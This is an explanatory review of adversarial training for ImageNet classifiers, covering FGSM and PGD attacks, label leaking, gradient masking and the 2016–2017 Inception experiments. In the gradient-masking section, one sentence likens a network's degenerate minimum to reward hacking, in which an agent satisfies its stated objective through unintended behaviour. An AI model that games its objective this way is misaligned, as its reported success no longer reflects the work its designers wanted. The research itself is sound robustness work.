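# Adversarial training of ImageNet classifiers, from Inception v3 to very deep residual networks

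## How adversarial training works and how robustness is measured on ImageNet

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. Someone who knows how a classifier computes its answer can usually make it misclassify a photograph through changes too small for people to notice. During adversarial training, a program repeatedly creates such altered images to fool the current version of the network, and the network trains on them with their correct labels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the method to cut a handwritten-digit classifier's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

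Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups tried adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that was then the standard test of image classification. Training took far more computation than on smaller datasets, and some networks that had seemed robust failed against stronger attacks. The experiments also provide evidence on whether a network must be larger to resist attack than to classify ordinary photographs well.

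The version of ImageNet used in these experiments has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, with a separate set of 50,000 validation images for testing (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*). Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose true class the network ranks first. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose true class is among the five ranked highest. "Accuracy" alone means top-1, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

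An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. These studies measure the size of the alteration by the perturbation limit ε, the most that any pixel value may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states ε on the 0 to 255 scale on which computers store colour values. At ε = 8, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may change at once. The limit is convenient for benchmarks, but *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) concedes that realistic attackers would probably do something else, such as make changes that no per-pixel limit describes well.

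### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every one that has a negative weight by ε, each change increases the score. The total increase is ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight.

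For an image of 299×299 pixels in three colours, n is 268,203. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. If the average absolute weight is 0.001, the score moves by 8/255 × 0.001 × 268,203, or about 8.4. If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, a shift from −4.2 to +4.2 raises the probability of the first class from 1.5% to 98.5%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, and every weight has size 0.001, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.016, roughly 500 times less than under the adversarial change. Training on noise is a poor defence for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier on images with random changes of the full permitted size, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial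 images.

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image its loss often behaves as if it were. (The loss is the number that training drives down; it is high when the network gives the true class a low probability.) That suggests a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y its true class, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. This single-step attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction.

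Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images against an ordinary Inception v3, a classifier from 2015. Top-1 accuracy fell by half even at the smallest limits, starting from ε = 2. Raising the limit as far as 32 barely reduced accuracy further, which makes sense if the gradient describes the loss only close to the image and one long step overshoots.

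The remedy in the same paper is the basic iterative method, which takes many short steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right\}$$

The step size α was 1. The Clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so ε = 16 gives 20 steps, enough for a pixel value to change by the full 16.

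Projected gradient descent, or PGD, became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It takes the same steps from a different starting point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

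The projection Π serves the same purpose as Clip. PGD-N means PGD with N steps. The random start matters because the loss can curve sharply around the original image, making the gradient there unreliable. It also lets an attacker run PGD several times from different points and keep the most damaging result.

### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training the mathematical form that most later work adopted:

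$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, with no entry larger than ε, that most increases the loss on an image. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data. If the worst-case loss were small for every image, no perturbation within the limit could fool the network.

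Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) point out that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general. Training therefore uses the perturbations that an attack finds instead. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. It then makes new altered images for the next batch, because the updated network is vulnerable to different perturbations.

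To test whether PGD comes close to finding the most damaging perturbation, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist. They also claimed that resisting strong attacks requires a significantly larger network than classifying unaltered images does. Their evidence came from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes), so in 2017 it was unclear whether either finding applied to ImageNet.

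Adversarial training can fail if the inner attack is too weak. Qin and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps, then attacked each version as hard as they could at ε = 8. Robust accuracy was 0% after training with one or two steps, 45.9% with four, and 46.1% with sixteen. The usual cause of such failures is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist near an input but the network's gradients don't lead the attack to them.

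The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has no term for clean images, but some groups keep clean images in training. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, gave equal weight to the losses on clean and altered images.

### What it costs

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass through the entire network to compute the gradient for the pixels. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K-step PGD takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With PGD-30, one update takes 31 forward passes and 31 backward passes.

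Going once through ImageNet's 1.28 million images with PGD-30 means running about 40 million images forward and backward through the network. Xie and colleagues went through the data 110 times, for a total of about 4.4 billion, compared with 141 million for ordinary training of the same length. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) give the factor for N attack steps as N rather than N + 1. The difference hardly matters at 30 steps but matters a good deal at one, where the true factor is two. People kept returning to single-step training in spite of its record because it needs so little computation.

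### Threat models and what the scores mean

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack may change each image, what the attacker knows about the network, and whether the attacker wants a specific wrong label or any wrong one.

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the weights and gradients of the network under attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered images on another network, and these images often fool the target too. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared the two attacks using a single-step method at ε = 16 on 10,000 images. An ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 69.6% when they computed the attack on that network, and 43.8% when they computed it on its successor, Inception v4.

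Transfer attacks are a form of black-box attack, but researchers define "black-box" differently. Kannan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the network, whereas *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the attacker as someone who can observe its outputs. White-box attacks should be the harder test, because an attacker who has the weights can also use any image that a transfer attacker could produce. If transferred images cause more errors than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is not working properly, and gradient masking is the first cause to suspect.

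The attacks in the formulas above are untargeted: they accept any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, and it only requires replacing the true class with the target and reversing the sign, so that the loss for the target goes down:

$$x_{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{target})\right)$$

Targeted attacks are arguably a good choice on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are very similar. Kurakin and colleagues considered it uninteresting if an attack only made a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, so they targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. Kannan and colleagues trained and tested only on targeted attacks, for much the same reason, and Xie and colleagues chose the target at random from the 1,000 classes.

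The price of this choice is a much easier test for the defender. A random target is usually something quite unlike the object in the photograph, while an untargeted attack can go for whichever rival class happens to be closest. Qin and colleagues ran both kinds on ResNet-152 networks (152-layer residual networks) that had gone through training with PGD-30, using 1,000 images:

| Perturbation limit in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Success rate of random-target attack |
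|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| ε = 16 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |

The last column shows the percentage of images that the model classified as the attacker's chosen class. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the model's accuracy, because the model can also assign an image to a different wrong class.

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) reports a ResNet-152 with 39.2% robust accuracy at ε = 16 under a random-target attack of 2,000 steps. This figure is not comparable to the 39.7% in the table, which is untargeted accuracy at ε = 4, and no conversion factor links the two. The ε = 16 network in the table has the same architecture and comes from the same public training code, but its accuracy under the untargeted attack was 6.3%.

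Researchers disagree about whether ε = 16 is a sensible limit. Kurakin and colleagues chose it as a maximum because people see such changes as faint noise or not at all. In their own attack images at ε = 16, Qin and colleagues saw pieces of other objects superimposed on the photographs, and they concluded that the limit was probably too large. Both observations may be correct. Kurakin and colleagues were attacking an undefended network, which noise-like changes can fool, but fooling an adversarially trained network may require adding something that resembles the wrong class.

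### Why every attack gives an upper bound

When an attack fails on an image, an adversarial example that the attack did not find may still exist within the limit. True robust accuracy, the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error, is therefore at most the share that survives a given attack.

The best network from Xie and colleagues kept 55.7% accuracy at ε = 16 under random-target PGD with 10 steps, but 42.6% with 2,000 steps. A sensible check is to add steps and see whether accuracy levels off. Xie and Yuille did this from 10 to 2,000 steps, and the curve flattened for a network trained only on adversarial images but not for networks also trained on clean ones. A flat curve is good evidence that more steps of the same attack will not lower accuracy further, but a different attack still might. The table above shows how much accuracy can change with the attack's goal.

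Certified defences, by contrast, prove a lower bound on accuracy under attack. As of 2019, these bounds were weak for ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues cite a certificate for 12% of ImageNet images, under a different distance measure that roughly corresponds to ε = 2.

### The networks

The earliest ImageNet experiments with adversarial training used Inception v3. Its building block, the Inception module, applies filters of several sizes to the image in parallel. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains that the module saves computation by replacing large filters with successive smaller ones. The version described in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) takes 299×299-pixel images and has 42 layers and about 23.8 million parameters. The original paper, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), reports a top-1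 error of 21.2%, or a clean accuracy of 78.8%.

Residual networks, or ResNets, consist of blocks that each take an input x, compute F(x), and output x + F(x). The addition lets both the signal and the gradient bypass each block, which keeps very deep networks trainable. ResNet-N has N layers. Stacking more blocks of the same kind makes a ResNet deeper, so ResNets suit experiments on capacity, meaning how complex a function a network can fit.

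Both kinds of network use batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each activation x, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β along with the other weights. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch, so the result for one image depends on which other images share its batch. In testing, the network uses stored values averaged over many training batches. The method assumes that all images in a batch come from the same distribution. A batch that mixes clean photographs with adversarial ones may violate that assumption, and the stored mean and variance then describe a blend of the two.

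## Single-step training of Inception v3, 2016

Until 2016, researchers had tested defences only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* described the first large attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on single-step adversarial examples, which require little enough computation to be practical for a dataset that big. They recommended batch normalization for training at this scale and found it important that every batch contain both clean and adversarial images.

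### The training recipe

Each update of the weights had four steps:

1. Read a batch of 32 images from the training set.
2. Use the network's current weights to make adversarial versions of 16 of them.
3. Put those 16 versions in place of their originals and leave the other 16 images alone.
4. Adjust the weights once to lower the loss on the mixed batch.

Because of the replacement, no photograph appears in both forms in the same batch. The loss function has one setting for the number of adversarial images and another for how much each of them counts:

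$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{adv}, y_i)\right)$$

Here m is the batch size (32), k is the number of adversarial images in the batch (16) and λ is the weight of an adversarial image relative to a clean one (0.3). The denominator is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8. The adversarial images contribute 4.8 of this, so they carry about 23% of the weight despite being half of the batch.

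Kurakin and colleagues used a single-step attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and they abbreviated it to "step l.l." For a photograph of a dog, the target might be an airplane. The attack does not use the true label, which later turned out to be important. Only half of each batch needs the extra forward and backward pass, so training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as usual.

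When Kurakin and colleagues kept ε fixed during training, the network became robust only to that value. They therefore drew a new ε for every adversarial image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, keeping only values between 0 and 16. The average ε was about 5.8, and roughly 72% of the adversarial images had an ε below 8.

Fifty machines worked in parallel, each with its own batch of 32, so one update used 1,600 images. Accuracy peaked at around 130,000 to 150,000 updates. A run of 150,000 updates processes 240 million images, or about 187 passes through the training set. The first 10,000 updates used clean images only, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Waiting longer to add adversarial images hardly affected clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by up to 4 points at large ε.

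To choose the mix, they varied the number of adversarial images per batch and tested each network with step l.l.:

| Adversarial images in a batch of 32 | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
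| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Raising the number of adversarial images from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and barely improved accuracy under attack, so 16 looked like a sensible compromise. But this comparison used only a single-step attack, so it could not show the weakness of mixed training that Xie and Yuille later found with multi-step attacks.

The second row is surprising because four adversarial images, which carry only about 4% of the weight in the loss if λ stayed at 0.3, raised accuracy at ε = 8 from 27.8% to 69.4%. Either robustness to this attack is very easy to learn, or the network lowered the loss in some easier way.

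### Results under the single-step attack

The main results come from networks trained and tested with the same attack, step l.l. The deeper network has two additional Inception modules.

| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3 | adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
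| Deeper network | ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper network | adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

Adversarial training raised the top-1 accuracy of Inception v3 on adversarial images with ε = 8 from 27.2% to 74.5%, and its top-5 accuracy from 55.1% to 92.0%. Top-1 accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points.

The drop in clean accuracy contrasted with earlier results. When Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on a network that classified handwritten digits, its error rate on unaltered images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which makes it harder for a network to fit its training data too closely. This helps when a network would otherwise memorize a small dataset, but ImageNet classifiers of the time still made many mistakes on their training images, so making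 the data harder to fit could easily lower their accuracy.

The standard training procedure for Inception v3 already included three other regularizers: dropout, which randomly disables units; label smoothing, which gives wrong classes a small share of the target probability; and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Turning off dropout, label smoothing or both lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised accuracy on adversarial images by 1 to 1.5 points. Reducing weight decay lowered both accuracies.

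In the table, the adversarially trained Inception v3 scored 73.5% at ε = 2 and 74.5% at ε = 8, which should have aroused suspicion. An attacker who may change each pixel value by 8 may also change it by 2, so a good attack can't get weaker as the limit rises. Step l.l. can, because it always takes the full step, even when a shorter one would work better. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that the 74.5% was misleading, because the network had learned to give the attack poor gradients.

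### Results under iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues reported that little of the robustness remained under multi-step attacks. They tested it with the basic iterative method and its targeted counterpart, the iterative least-likely-class method ("iter. l.l.").

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iter. l.l. | ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
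| Iter. l.l. | adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Under the iterative least-likely class method at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training helped most at ε = 2, where it raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Under the basic iterative method, it slightly reduced top-1 accuracy at every value of ε.

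The basic iterative figures are doubtful. An untargeted attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a targeted one, but at ε = 16 the basic iterative attack left the ordinary network with 25.9% accuracy, while the targeted attack left it with 0.7%. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran the same basic method with their own settings and reported a 100.0% success rate against an ordinary Inception v3. The 2016 version was probably a weak attack, so the iter. l.l. rows are more reliable.

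Changing the network's activation function helped a little. Inception v3 normally uses ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Kurakin and colleagues also tried functions that level off or fall for large inputs, among them

$$\mathrm{ReluDecay}_\beta(x) = \frac{\mathrm{relu}(x)}{1+\beta\,\mathrm{relu}(x)^2}$$

Training with the single-step least-likely-class method (step l.l.) and β = 0.1 raised accuracy against the iterative version of the attack (iter. l.l.) from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. Accuracy on clean images fell from 77.5% to 75.3%.

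Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on iterative examples, but the network did not become robust and its clean accuracy dropped significantly. Running 20 attack steps on half of each batch also multiplies the computation of ordinary training by about eleven. They speculated that resisting such a large class of inputs might take much larger models, and Mądry and colleagues came to a similar view the next year from their experiments on small images. The failed ImageNet run is weak evidence for this view, since a poor choice of settings could have produced the same outcome.

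### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained on step l.l. instead of the better-known FGSM because FGSM gave absurd results. In the table below, each network trained on one attack and then faced the same attack in testing:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

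The FGSM-trained network classified attacked images much more accurately than clean ones. At ε = 8, it misclassified the original but correctly classified the attacked version for at least 12.1% of the validation images (about 6,050).

They suggested that because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation in a simple, predictable way, the network can eventually learn to identify the label from the perturbation instead of from the photograph. They called this label leaking. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the adversarial version correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when the attack did not.

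Label leaking also occurs on MNIST, where nobody had noticed it before. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" re-examined the digit classifier from 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy under attack was still low enough to look plausible.

The effect vanished when they built the test images without the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps produce more varied perturbations. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other single-step attack that uses the true label. One substitute is to run FGSM with the class the network predicts.

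For training, they compared seven single-step attacks and two kinds of random noise after 90,000 updates. These are the results for the methods that they tested with FGSM:

| Images used in training | Clean | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| One step towards maximum uncertainty | 76.4% | 59.5% |
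| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Step l.l. | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random noise, full ε up or down | 76.5% | 35.0% |
| Random noise, bell-shaped | 76.6% | 34.4% |

Training with random noise did not help, as had already been found on digits. Steps towards a random class and steps towards the least likely class worked equally well, and the final experiments used the least likely class. The FGSM score of 85.3% is an artefact of label leaking.

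The third row is odd because training on this attack barely helped, even though the attack is identical to FGSM for most images, where the predicted class is the true class. Evidently, an attack that is good for avoiding label leaking in a test can still be poor for training.

Removing the true label from training probably does not solve the problem entirely. The step l.l. network in this comparison was never trained on perturbations made from true labels, but its accuracy under FGSM still rose from 72.9% at ε = 2 to 76.2% at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues attributed such increases to label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking without the use of true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of single-step training. As evidence, it shows that after training, the gradients at clean and perturbed images were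 slightly negatively correlated for ε between about 1 and 3. A step meant to increase the loss may then reduce it, even if the network has not decoded any label.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) objects to the remedy for a different reason. In its experiments, FGSM did more damage than the least-likely-class and random variants, both to ordinary networks and to networks trained on any of the three. The paper keeps FGSM because adversarial training needs strong attacks. That argument has some merit, but an attack that is strong against an ordinary network can become useless once the network adapts to it, as the 88.7% figure shows.

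Later work supports the idea that networks can decode labels from perturbations. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) reports networks that classify a single-step adversarial example as whatever label the attacker used to make it, even if that label is wrong. A correlation between gradients would not by itself explain this behavior. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* builds on the idea by trying to remove label information from the perturbations so that single-step training doesn't collapse.

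### Depth and width

The 2016 experiments also gave the first evidence from ImageNet on whether robustness needs larger networks. Kurakin and colleagues made Inception v3 deeper by adding two modules. With adversarial training, the deeper network reached 78.1% accuracy on clean images and 75.6% on step l.l. adversarial examples at ε = 8, compared with 77.6% and 74.5% for the original. They concluded that the deeper network benefits more from adversarial training and loses less clean accuracy.

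Their results support this only in part. At ε = 8, adversarial training added 47.3 points to the original network and 45.6 to the deeper one. The deeper network gained less at the other three limits too, and its final accuracy was higher because it started higher. The deeper network did lose less clean accuracy, 0.6 points instead of 0.8, but that difference is no bigger than the spread among their ordinary Inception v3 networks, which scored between 78.2% and 78.4% in different experiments.

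Adding modules also changes several things about a network at once, so for a cleaner comparison they kept the architecture fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. A convolution slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces one map of where its pattern occurs. Doubling the filters also doubles the number of maps the next layer receives, so most layers have four times as many weights. For each ρ, they trained one network with step l.l. examples and one without.

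Clean accuracy kept rising with ρ, though more and more slowly. A wider network would therefore do better under attack even if it were no more robust in any interesting sense. To correct for this, they measured robustness as a ratio:

$$\text{accuracy ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy on adversarial images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

When the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy is 1, the attack does not reduce accuracy. In the main results, the original Inception v3 under step l.l. at ε = 8 has a ratio of 0.35 (27.2/78.4) with ordinary training and 0.96 (74.5/77.6) with adversarial training. A ratio above 1, such as the 1.16 of the FGSM-trained network with leaked labels, means that the attack is defective.

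With ordinary training, the ratio peaked at an intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that the widest networks had begun to overfit. With adversarial training, the ratio rose consistently with width and approached 1 under single-step attacks for networks of twice the normal size. The researchers could not train networks large enough to find where the improvement would stop. Under iterative attacks, wider networks also tended to be more robust, with exceptions, but none came close to a ratio of 1.

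Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar effect on handwritten digits, although only for clean images. When they widened their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, the error rate rose from 0.94% to 1.14% with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it fell from 0.84% to an average of 0.78%, helped by a better rule for when to stop training. In both studies, extra width was more useful when adversarial examples made the training task harder.

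The ImageNet trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is clearest under the attack used in training. The ratio would approach 1 whether wider networks were better at resisting perturbations or at making a single-step attack fail. Under iterative attacks, which are more informative here, the trend was less regular and robustness stayed low at every width.

### Transfer and the case for black-box safety

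A network that fails under iterative white-box attacks could still be safe if attackers never see its weights. Kurakin and colleagues therefore measured how well each attack transfers between networks. They used four networks with ordinary training: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. For each pair, they used one network, the source, to alter 1,000 validation images at ε = 16. They kept the images that the source classified correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these altered images that the other network also misclassified.

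With one copy of Inception v3 as the source, the results were:

| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate to the other Inception v3 copy | Transfer rate to Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 33% |
| Iter. l.l. | 100% | 13% | 9% |

The more an attack lowered the source network's accuracy, the less well it transferred to other networks. This may be because many small steps tailor the perturbation to the exact weights of one network, while a single step exploits weaknesses that similar networks share.

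Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training protected against single-step attacks, which transfer well, but not against iterative attacks. Iterative attacks transfer badly, so an attacker without the weights would have trouble using them. They concluded that this provides "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

The low transfer rates are partly due to the filtering. When every altered image was counted, the second Inception v3 had an error rate of 52% under FGSM and 51% under the basic iterative method. Only iter. l.l. remained clearly weaker, at 32%, compared with an error rate of about 22% for an ordinary Inception v3 on clean images. Poor transfer is also not inherent to iterative attacks. Dong and colleagues made one that transferred better than FGSM by having each step follow an accumulated average of past gradients.

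The more serious gap is that all four networks in the experiment had ordinary training, while the argument depends on attacks transferring poorly to an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues tested transfer to an adversarially trained network in 2017 and found an error rate of up to 40.8% on transferred images, against 26.6% under the white-box step l.l. attack.

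## Gradient masking and ensemble training of Inception models, 2017

The adversarially trained Inception v3 from 2016 made more errors on adversarial images transferred from other models than under a white-box attack, a sign of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective, which a network trained with a single-step attack can satisfy without becoming robust. They found good evidence that the 2016 network had done so.

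### Two ways to lower the single-step loss

The min-max objective calls for weights that keep the loss low at the worst image within the perturbation limit. Single-step training substitutes the image that one gradient step happens to reach:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x_{FGSM}, y)\right]$$

The weights θ enter this expression twice. They determine how the network classifies the altered image, and because the attack uses the network's gradient, they also determine what the altered image is. Training can therefore drive the loss down by making the network robust, so that no image within the limit has a high loss:

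$$L(\theta, x_{FGSM}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

It can also drive the loss down by making the attack weak. The single step then lands on a harmless image while harmful ones remain nearby:

$$L(\theta, x_{FGSM}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. Both outcomes score equally well on the objective, so it does not favour the robust one. They compare the effect to reward hacking, in which an agent maximizes its stated objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

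The argument assumes a network flexible enough to bend its loss surface around the training images. For some digit classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss after a single-step attack as a share of the loss after a strong iterative attack. With adversarial training, the share fell from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% in another. In a fully connected network whose loss was close to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. These results hint that a more flexible network may find the degenerate solution more easily, which counts against the hope that larger networks would rescue single-step training.

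### Evidence in the loss surface

On 1,000 random ImageNet test images, the same share for step l.l., the single-step attack towards the least likely class, was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. For Inception-ResNet v2, a larger model that adds residual connections to Inception modules, adversarial training reduced it from 17% to 8%. The true maximum loss may be higher than the iterative attack found, so these figures may overstate how well a single step does.

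The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 after adversarial training, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The gradient at the original image therefore gave almost no information about the direction of a multi-step perturbation.

The loss surface around each image had become steeper, with the average size of the gradient rising from 0.10 to 0.17, but the gradient pointed in a direction that was little use to an attack. A flat surface could produce similar symptoms, since a gradient near zero also gives an attack little information. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp curvature close to the image, which hid the larger slope further out.

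Tramèr and colleagues also looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations for each of 500 correctly classified images, all of size ε and partly aligned with the gradient. For the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. For the adversarially trained network, when ε was 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the rest. Because the search depends on the gradient, finding none could mean either robustness or gradient masking. The other measurements make masking the better explanation for many of those images.

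### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues turned this into an attack called R+Step-LL:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{adv} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{LL})\right)$$

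Here 𝒩(0, I) is random noise and y_LL is the least likely class. The untargeted version, R+FGSM, uses the true class and adds the gradient step instead of subtracting it. Each version computes only one gradient.

With ε = 16 and α = 8, every pixel value first moves up or down by 8 at random and then moves by 8 in the direction that the gradient indicates. The two moves cancel for about half of the pixel values, which end up where they began. The total change is therefore smaller than in the original attack, but it does more damage. These are the error rates on 10,000 images:

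| White-box attack, ε = 16 | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| R+Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Iter. l.l., two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

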